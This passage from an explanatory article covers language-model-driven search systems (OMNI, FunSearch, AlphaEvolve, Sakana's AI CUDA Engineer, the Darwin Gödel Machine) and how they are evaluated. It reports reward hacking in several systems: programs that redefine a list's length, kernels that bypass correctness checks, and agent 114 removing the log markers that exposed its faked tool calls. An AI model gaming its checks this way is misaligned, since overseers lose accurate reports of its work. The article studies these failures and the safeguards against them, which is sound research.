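Zhang and colleagues argue that simple formulas for interestingness keep failing like this, and use a language model instead. Such models have learned from huge amounts of human writing, including what people find interesting or boring. In its basic form, OMNI chooses tasks for a learning agent from a fixed list:

1. The program regularly tests the agent on the tasks and keeps a running average of its success rate on each.
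2. It averages that figure again to get a second estimate that changes more slowly. The difference between the two is the learning progress. A fall counts as much as a rise, so the agent also practises tasks it is forgetting.
3. It gives a language model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well and a few examples of good choices. The model then labels other tasks as interesting or boring.
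4. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and converts all the weights into probabilities.

For example, if the recent success rate on a task is 40 per cent and the slower estimate is 30 per cent, the learning progress is 10 percentage points. If both are 90 per cent, it is zero. Before taking the difference, the program adjusts the figures to give more weight to tasks with low success rates and to allow for how often random actions would succeed.

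The last step greatly reduces the time the agent spends on boring tasks. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed the same learning progress, the agent would spend 86 per cent of its training on the boring ones without the language model and 0.6 per cent with it. Boring tasks stay on the list, so the agent can still practise a task mistakenly labelled boring, but it rarely will.

The language model and its instructions stay the same, so the criterion is fixed. The model's outputs can still change as the agent learns, because they depend on what the agent can already do.

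### What OMNI achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, in which the agent collects materials and makes tools. The researchers chose 15 Crafter tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring repeats, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. BabyAI is a small grid of rooms with 1,364 tasks made of up to five instructions each, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks.

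The comparison methods chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 per cent in the kitchen.

| Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
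| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen (unlimited) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Choosing tasks at random did badly in Crafter because 91 per cent of the tasks were impossible. Choosing them by learning progress avoided those but spent much of the training on repeats. OMNI raised the average success rate on the interesting tasks to 78 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for learning progress alone. It also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them, probably because an agent that is good at collecting one piece of wood can often collect several. In BabyAI, OMNI learned twice as many tasks as learning progress alone, but less than 1 per cent of the total.

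To test how good the language model's choices were, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with an oracle that already had the right answers. The agent's results were almost the same. OMNI also did well when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood".

These results show that even GPT-3, the long-outdated model that judged the Crafter tasks, could recognise repeats and rewordings. They provide less evidence about whether a model can recognise a valuable new idea, because Zhang and colleagues had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and every boring task was a variation on one of those. A mathematician judging AM's concepts had a harder job, because nobody had sorted them in advance.

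### When the model also proposes the tasks

The kitchen had no preset list of tasks, so GPT-4 was given the tasks the agent could and could not yet do and suggested new ones that would be both learnable and interesting. The comparison methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. OMNI's lead there may therefore come as much from easier tasks as from more interesting ones, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

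GPT-4 also wrote the code that checks whether the agent has completed each task. In one published example, the task is to slice a potato with a knife. The code checks that the potato is visible, then that the knife is visible, then that the potato is sliced. It does not check that the agent used the knife. This may be harmless in a simulated kitchen, but an agent learns from the code, not the description, so it can learn to exploit any gap between them.

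OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor, extends the approach to whole environments. Language models write the code for a simulated world, such as an obstacle course, and the reward for completing it. A model then compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and rejects the task if it adds nothing interesting. The system can in principle create any task that a computer can simulate, but mistakes could go unnoticed in the additional code.

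Bradley and colleagues introduced quality-diversity through AI feedback in 2023 for stories, poems and opinion pieces. Language models write variations on stored texts, rate the quality of each variation, and place it in the archive by features such as tone or genre. As with AlexNet and the evolved images, a trained model both defines the cells and scores what goes into them. Bradley and colleagues found that the model's ratings agreed reasonably well with people's. Researchers also use quality-diversity algorithms to find varied inputs that make AI models fail.

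### How reliable a judge of interest must be

Reasonable agreement on average may not be enough, because a search tends to keep texts the judge overrated, just as MAP-Elites keeps gaits with lucky scores. If the judge consistently overrates a certain style, retesting will not correct the mistake.

Interesting results are also rare, so even an accurate judge can end up accepting mostly dull ones. Lenat estimated that when Eurisko searched for new microchip components, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Suppose a judge is right 95 per cent of the time about both interesting and dull candidates. Out of 50,000 candidates, 100 would be interesting and 49,900 dull. The judge would accept 95 of the interesting ones and 2,495 of the dull ones, so 96 per cent of what it accepted would be dull. If it were right 99 per cent of the time, 83 per cent would still be dull.

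Crafter had only six boring tasks for each interesting one. The same 95 per cent judge would accept about 14 of the interesting tasks and 4 or 5 of the boring ones, so about three-quarters of the tasks it accepted would be interesting. A model that works well on a short list may therefore do badly as the filter for an open-ended generator, even if its accuracy stays the same.

In a recent test, Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which did not match the human archive. This test is closer to real open-ended search than Crafter is, because nobody had decided in advance which pictures were interesting. However, it covers only one kind of image, and comparing archives by looking at them is imprecise.

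Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show flaws once a search optimises against it. Their own experiments involved little such optimisation, because in Crafter and BabyAI the model chose from a fixed list of tasks, and the agent was rewarded for completing tasks, not for the model's ratings. They warn that if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting, those ratings might become unreliable. They suggest correcting the model with new human ratings as often as necessary.

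## Evolving programs with language models: AlphaEvolve and exploited evaluators

OMNI used a language model as the judge. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use language models to generate programs and ordinary code, written by the user, to judge them. They have produced new mathematics and useful engineering, but AlphaEvolve's users have also found many programs that raised the score without solving the problem.

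### The FunSearch loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, which searches for programs that build mathematical objects or solve practical problems. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program with one function to improve. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one of several separate populations, called islands, at random. It draws two programs from that island, favouring high scores and short code.
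2. It shows a language model both programs, with the lower-scoring one first, and asks for the next version.
3. It runs the new program and discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid object.
4. It scores each valid program and stores it on its parents' island.

Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

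FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set here is a collection of lists of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. The lists are added position by position, counting 3 as 0, 4 as 1 and so on. FunSearch found a cap set with 512 members, larger than any previously known, although only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. A computer can check this result completely. For any two different lists, exactly one other list would bring the sum to all zeros, so the computer only has to confirm that this other list is missing from the set for each of the set's 130,816 pairs.

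### What AlphaEvolve takes from MAP-Elites

FunSearch evolves a function of up to about 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines in any programming language. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score was that of the best object it found.

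The evaluator does not change during an AlphaEvolve run. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a mathematician who used the system describes this as keeping the meaning of success fixed. The user still has to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics.

AlphaEvolve's developers say its archive draws on MAP-Elites and on island populations, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that they give few details. OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation, gives each island a grid whose axes are typically a program's length and how much its text differs from that of other programs. Programs compete for the cells as they do in MAP-Elites.

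The grid has a smaller role in OpenEvolve than in MAP-Elites. According to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), OpenEvolve uses the grid to supply extra programs for the language model to read, and chooses the parent by a separate rule. This rule favours high-scoring programs, whereas MAP-Elites picks parents without regard to score.

The grid still seems to improve results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two kinds of MAP-Elites with simply keeping the highest scorers, and surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites. But a grid based on code length gives little protection against exploits, because a short exploit and a long one can occupy different cells and each can displace a genuine program.

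### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". The first problem they tried was to find how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the areas numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

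For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a function by sampling it at 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an estimated area of 1 but a true area of 0.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with limited heights and steps of fixed width. A computer can find the area under such a function exactly by adding up rectangles, so no part of the function goes unchecked between sampling points. The same restriction worked on related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the best known bounds.

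Accurate evaluators are often slow. For another problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator they call leaky, which rounded numbers, and a slower one that used exact fractions. For a problem about polynomials, they sampled fewer points during the search and rechecked the results with more points afterwards. Rechecking catches a false result, but the search may already have spent much of its time pursuing it.

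*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) used AlphaEvolve to speed up the verification code, sometimes 10,000-fold. This makes larger searches practical, but an error in the faster code would create a new loophole. Rechecking the finished structures with the original code would guard against that.

An evaluator can also have too few test cases. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematician logged how candidates behaved at each stage of a reference case, which helped identify perfect scores that came from weak tests or a scoring defect.

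Partial credit creates a further difficulty. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the May 2026 study of AlphaEvolve's mathematical users, includes a conversation between a mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team about finding a small number of flat cuts that slice every edge of a shape. An all-or-nothing score gave the search no signal of progress. Credit for slicing most of the edges would help, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99 per cent of them is very different from slicing them all. The team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

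### The list that changed its length

The study followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments in three months. The researchers describe reward hacks as a frequent failure. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length".

A Python program can define its own type of list and set the number that the list returns when other code checks its length. If an evaluator scores a set of points by its length, such a list could hold 10 points but return a length of 1,000. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but it did not need to, because the evaluator relied on the candidate's own code to measure the candidate. Protecting the evaluator from modification, as Lenat did with part of Eurisko, therefore doesn't prevent this exploit. An evaluator could prevent it by copying the points one at a time into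 an ordinary list and counting those.

The researchers do not report how many of the experiments contained exploits. They judged that exploits were frequent mainly from interviews and from messages between the participants and the AlphaEvolve team. One participant recalled often thinking that a run was going well when it was exploiting the evaluator.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to evolve kernels, small programs that perform calculations on graphics processors, and kept successful kernels in an archive to build on. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

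The evaluator was supposed to confirm that a kernel gave the same answer as PyTorch before crediting its speed. Programmers outside the company soon found that some kernels passed without doing the full calculation. One appeared to reuse memory in which PyTorch had left the correct answer. Another had a reported speed-up of about 150 times, but it ran about three times slower than PyTorch after a programmer corrected it.

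Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company said it had strengthened the evaluator and would revise its paper and results.

The timing may have been accurate, since a kernel that skips most of its work finishes sooner. The error was in the pass-or-fail correctness check. Selecting for speed made this error worse, because kernels that skipped the work could run faster than those that did it. Filling the memory with meaningless values before each test would have stopped a kernel from reusing an old answer.

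### How one exploit spreads

Once an exploit enters the archive, its inflated score makes it a likely parent. FunSearch groups programs that have the same scores on all test inputs, then chooses a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature setting. Lower temperatures favour high scores more strongly.

Suppose an island has 20 groups, 19 of them with equal scores and one made up of copies of an exploit. The table shows how often FunSearch would choose the exploit.

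| Exploit's lead over the other groups | Chance of choosing it in one draw |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 × T | 13% |
| 3 × T | 51% |
| 5 × T | 89% |

FunSearch draws two programs for each prompt. If the exploit's score leads by 3 × T and the draws are independent, about three-quarters of the prompts would include the exploit. Those prompts would present it as the better version, and the language model would generate a program meant to improve on it. A language model can copy a delicate trick from the code in its prompt, whereas random mutation might break it.

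The resets then carry the exploit to other islands. Suppose there are ten islands, and one has an exploit that outscores every genuine program. That island survives each reset, and each of the five cleared islands has a one-in-five chance of restarting from it. On average, two islands have the exploit after the first reset and about four after the second. Once at least five have it, only islands with the exploit survive, so the next reset spreads it to all ten. The exploit takes about four resets on average, or 16 hours, to reach every island.

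Other systems spread their best programs faster. DeepEvolve, described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), copies the best program on each island to neighbouring islands and always shows the language model the current best program. The system in *RankEvolve* (2026) doesn't let a program migrate twice. This slows the spread of an exploit, but the exploit's offspring could still migrate.

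### Criticising the evaluator before the run

The AlphaEvolve team tried to find loopholes before the search could exploit them. They gave a language model, acting as a critic, a list of common patterns that had led to exploits during development. The critic checks the user's setup for these patterns before a run. The user can also test the starting program and inspect its scores and a picture of its output. These checks take little time and compute compared with a full run, which can involve thousands of language-model calls over several days.

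The researchers found the critic effective at identifying common exploits in advance, and users said it helped them find flaws sooner. But exploits still often appeared during the runs. A critic that relies on known patterns will probably miss new tricks, and participants found exploits such as the redefined list hard to foresee. The researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective. They give no detection rate and do not compare users with and without the critic.

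The mathematicians closed many of the remaining loopholes by trial and error. They checked the results of short runs and corrected the setup before starting runs of several days. They had no strict limits on computing costs, so other users may find this approach expensive. More people now have to write such evaluators, because Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

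### Inspecting programs before they reproduce

Vesper, the system introduced in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, uses the separate AI inspector described earlier to look for exploits during the run and keep suspected ones from reproducing.

The researchers tested Vesper on a packing problem. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached about 2.636. Without inspection, runs with the stronger of two language models recorded scores above 10 billion, which a short calculation shows to be impossible:

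1. The circles do not overlap and the square has an area of 1, so π × (r₁² + … + r₂₆²) is at most 1.
2. For any 26 numbers, the square of their sum is at most 26 times the sum of their squares.
3. The square of the sum of the radii is therefore at most 26/π.
4. The sum itself is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88.

For the runs without inspection, the researchers discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best result. This cutoff cannot reject a valid packing, unlike the 0.015 cutoff that other researchers used for cloud-scheduling programs. A cutoff of 3 would still miss an exploit that scored 2.7.

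Each condition in the table had two runs. In some, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The numbers of programs and the percentages are averages, and the scores are the best from either run.

| Model | Database | Inspection | Programs per run | Flagged | Best score after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | not measured | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
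| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | not measured | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | No | 110 | not measured | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | No | 90 | not measured | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |

Every run had the same budget of 40 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. That budget cost about $391 with the stronger model and $42 with the weaker one. Inspection used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. When the stronger model ran without the database, its runs took 20 hours with inspection and 17.1 hours without inspection.

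No impossible score got past the inspector in these runs, but the researchers do not report how many subtler exploits it missed or how many genuine programs it wrongly flagged. The shares of programs it flagged are not detection rates, because nobody separately established how many exploits there were.

Inspection also did not raise the best score in any of the four comparisons. The researchers conclude that it helped the stronger model, but after they excluded impossible scores, that model did equally well with and without inspection when it had no database, and worse with inspection when it had one. Most scores were already close to the best known, which left little room for improvement, and two runs per condition are too few to show whether inspection helps.

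The runs without inspection found packings as good as any in the test, even though they also produced exploits that scored above 10 billion. This is also evidence against the strongest warning about exploits, that a single one can make further search meaningless. The exploits may have appeared late, or genuine programs may have survived on other islands. Inspection is still useful when nobody knows the highest possible score, because there is no simple cutoff for separating exploits from genuine improvements.

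### Do stronger models exploit evaluators more?

The Vesper researchers conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they compared only two models. The weaker model also inspected the output of both, so it may have missed some of its own exploits. But even without inspection, its best scores were below 2.64, so it seems not to have produced impossible scores as the stronger model did.

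*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend across a larger group of models. The researchers gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. More capable models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, although none eliminated it.

The two findings may be compatible because Vesper's inspector looks for programs that exploit the evaluator, while the gap in SpecBench also includes programs whose parts do not work together. Some of the programs behind that gap were clear exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues also found that longer searches did not reliably reduce the gap. With OpenAI's Codex agent, the gap was largest when the search always kept the highest-scoring program so far.

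### Results that passed further checks

Many results from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have held up under checks beyond the original score. FunSearch used generated examples to evolve a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tested the rule on four separate benchmark sets. The rule used 2.5 to 5.3 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while a standard method used 4.9 to 6.1 per cent more. A trick that worked only on the original examples would probably have failed this test.

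Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent and improved on it in 20 per cent. In one case, it arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The evaluator added up the overlaps using rounded numbers, so it could not confirm a total of exactly zero. The researchers accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰, then used a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement exists.

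*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) converts the final solution into exact fractions, rounding where necessary in the direction that cannot make the result look better than it is. Its bound on the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices is therefore free from numerical errors. For one of AlphaEvolve's constructions, Georgiev and colleagues went further and used other AI systems to write a proof and verify it in a proof checker.

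Putting engineering results to use checks them in a different way. By May 2025, a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year, recovering 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 20 per cent reduction in the extra data that one of Google's databases writes to storage. These are Google's own figures, but they come from working systems, where a rule that only exploited a simulator would be unlikely to save anything.

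People can draw the wrong conclusion about a larger question from a correct score. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for sets of numbers with unusually few distinct sums and products. For prime numbers around one billion, it found sets that beat the expected growth rate. Their analysis suggested that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would disappear for much larger ones.

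In another case, Georgiev and colleagues were wrong about which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true for all the polynomials they were studying. They asked AlphaEvolve for counterexamples to the pairs they thought would fail, but for some of these it found none. They then realised that they had overlooked the consequences of requiring each polynomial's roots to add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities based on AlphaEvolve's results, and another mathematician later proved both.

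## The Darwin Gödel Machine: self-modifying agents and a fixed score

AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a user's problem, but the code that runs the search stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves the agents that write the code. It keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own programs, and uses a fixed benchmark score to help set how likely each agent is to reproduce. Researchers at the University of British Columbia developed the DGM with Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer.

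The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible for most practical changes, so the DGM makes a change and tests the result. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, count both the Gödel machine and Eurisko among the forerunners of today's self-improving agents.

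### How the agents rewrite themselves

Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which contains its instructions, tools and way of working. The agents can change this code but not the model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The DGM then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one general improvement.
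3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The DGM tests the new agent on benchmark tasks.
5. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

The last step is a minimal criterion, so a low score does not keep an agent out of the archive. In the main run, 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code. Agents do not compete for cells in the archive, so an exploit cannot displace a genuine agent in the way the toppling robot did in the worked example.

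The benchmark score matters when the DGM picks parents. An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and has n working offspring gets this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The DGM picks parents at random in proportion to their weights. The table gives some examples.

| Share of tasks solved | Working offspring | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
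| 50% | 4 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.99 |

An agent that solves 30 per cent of its tasks and has no offspring is slightly more likely to become a parent than one that solves 50 per cent and has four. The formula also limits how fast an exploit can spread. It never gives an agent a weight above 1, whereas FunSearch's exponential rule has no such ceiling. An agent that used an exploit to score 95 per cent would be only about twice as likely to become a parent as a genuine agent that scored 50 per cent, if neither had offspring. The DGM never picks an agent with a perfect score, so an agent that used an exploit to pass every task would have no offspring.

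### Results on two benchmarks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, which contains real problems from open-source Python projects. Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. In both, a task counts as solved if the agent's code passes tests that the agent cannot see.

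The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

These scores are from 2025, and the models that produced them are now long out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Both faults affect the first agent as well as the best one, and the two used the same model, so the rise is more informative than either score.

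The researchers also ran versions of the DGM with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

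Without an archive, the agents barely improved, because one bad modification handicapped all later ones. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored below their own parents. The Polyglot differences are probably real, since three runs of the full DGM had a standard deviation of only 2.3 percentage points. The SWE-bench comparison is less certain. A run of the full DGM cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 when either the archive or self-improvement was removed, so some of the advantage may come from higher spending.

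The scores used in the search also overstated progress. On the smaller set of Polyglot tasks, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, but on the full benchmark it rose by only 16.5 points. The first agent did about equally well on both, so the smaller set was not just easier. The best agent probably scored higher on the smaller set partly by luck, like the overrated gaits in MAP-Elites, or because it was particularly suited to those tasks.

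### Did the agents learn general skills?

An agent could have scored well by storing answers, because the model that proposed improvements saw the hidden SWE-bench tests, although the agents did not see them while solving tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorised particular tests. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on the other benchmark.

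| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

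The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Stored answers to SWE-bench tasks could not explain this, so it is good evidence of general improvement. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less elsewhere. The researchers conclude that this agent's improvements also carry over to other models, but gains of just over one percentage point are weak support for that.

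### The hallucination experiment

The clearest exploit came from a separate experiment that tried to use the DGM to make agents more reliable. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked from a very long text, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running anything. In one case, it listed six tests as passed without having run any of them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the agent later read such false records and treated its changes as tested.

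The researchers scored agents on how well they avoided faking tool calls. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it ran a tool. A language model that faked a tool call tended to imitate the log, including the markers, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a fake. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding detected fakes. If there were none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

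The DGM ran for 150 iterations. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, although its instructions said not to change them. With no markers to copy, the model could keep faking tool calls undetected. Comments in the new code describe the change as a tidier way to record tool calls. The change raised the agent's score regardless of why the agent made it.

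Agent 96 scored 1.67, or 5 of a possible 6 points over the three tasks, without removing the markers. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting claims of tool use from the model's text when no tool had run. The researchers judge that agent 96 solved the problem to some extent. Agent 114 scored higher without solving it, so selection by score alone would have favored agent 114.

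Agent 114 got past the check without seeing or changing the functions that calculated the score, which the researchers had hidden from the agents during self-modification. It changed the log that those functions read, much as a program in AlphaEvolve redefined the length of a list. The researchers found that such exploits were more frequent when the agents could see the functions, so hiding the functions seems to help, but the researchers give no figures.

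The experiment shows that this kind of exploit can occur, but provides little evidence of how often. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe one exploit in detail, and Sakana AI says that agents removed the markers in "some cases". Three tasks are also very few for judging agent 96. The researchers argue that they are enough because a model that fakes tool use in one task is likely to do so in others. But an agent that faked it in one task out of ten would still have a 73 per cent chance of not faking it in any of the three.

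### Which safeguard caught the exploit

The researchers had several safeguards in place. The table shows what each did about the missing markers.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Effect on the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with limited internet access | Keep agents from affecting other systems | None, because agent 114 changed only its own code |
| Time limits | Stop runaway processes | None |
| Parent selection outside the agents' code | Keep agents from choosing which of them reproduce | None, because the exploit raised the score that selection used |
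| Hidden scoring functions | Make the score harder to exploit | Did not prevent it |
| Record of every code change | Let people trace what each agent altered | Revealed it |

Sakana AI credits the record of changes with letting the researchers see that the markers had disappeared. The sandbox and time limits would help if an agent attacked another system or used too much computing power, but they do not check whether a score is genuine.

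The record helps only if somebody reads it. A person can review 150 changes, but a longer search or more complicated code would be much harder to review. A perfect score after two modifications also gives people a reason to inspect the agent, which a smaller gain might not. The researchers found agent 114 after the DGM had scored it, so their review did not keep the exploit out of the search.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest giving future systems a part that can evaluate and halt the rest but that agents cannot modify. Lenat protected some of Eurisko's code for a similar reason, but protecting the scoring functions would not have stopped agent 114. If the sandbox itself had recorded every tool call, and the scoring functions had compared that record with the model's claims, an agent could have changed its own log without affecting the score.

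The researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in any of the agents. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the resulting faults worse.

### Scoring agents by their descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak connection. The measures that the DGM and a similar system used to choose parents correlated with how well an agent's descendants eventually performed at between 0.27 and 0.44.

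The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by adding up the tests passed by the agent and all its descendants, then dividing by the number they attempted. Suppose agent A passes 24 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 30 of 120, while agent B passes 18 of 60 and its descendants pass 66 of 120. A's own pass rate is higher, at 40 per cent to B's 30. But B and its descendants together pass 84 of 180 tests, or 47 per cent, while A and its descendants pass 54 of 180, or 30 per cent, so the system favours B as a parent.

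This measure had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The best agent found with it solved 56.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 53.3 and 50 per cent for the two earlier systems, and the search used less than half the computing time. But the measure still depends on the benchmark. If an agent's descendants inherited an exploit, their inflated scores would all count in the agent's favour and could make its line look promising.

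### What later systems let agents change

In the DGM, the researchers wrote the instructions for proposing improvements, and the agents could not change them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this part editable too, so an agent can improve how it searches for improvements. They kept the evaluator, the tasks, the language model and the number of iterations fixed, along with parent selection in the main experiments, partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation.

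On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents raised the score from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the DGM's. Hyperagents also worked outside coding. In one test, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers, and the best agents were right about 71 per cent of the time on papers not used in the search. A hand-adapted version of the DGM reached 59 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

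The researchers also let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. This setup averaged 0.491 over two kinds of task, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant either, so the experiment gives no clear performance reason to let the agents rewrite the rule.

Some agents wrote their own error checks. One version of the paper-reviewing agent accepted 99 per cent of papers and was right only 49 per cent of the time. A check that an earlier agent had added flagged the imbalance, and accuracy rose to 63 per cent after a correction. The score already penalised this error, so the example does not show that agents would report an exploit that raised their scores.

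Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that agents could game the evaluation, but describe no case of this in their own runs. They withheld the final test tasks from the agents to prevent them from learning the answers, but acknowledge that agents could still exploit the training score. They also warn that their safeguards may be strained as such systems grow more capable. Another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, changes the evaluation criteria during the search.

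Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task scores from the search in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Their system, ELITE, makes several modifications to the same parent. A language model then reads the resulting code and combines the compatible changes into one new agent. Fixed checks confirm only that the agent runs and that its basic functions work.
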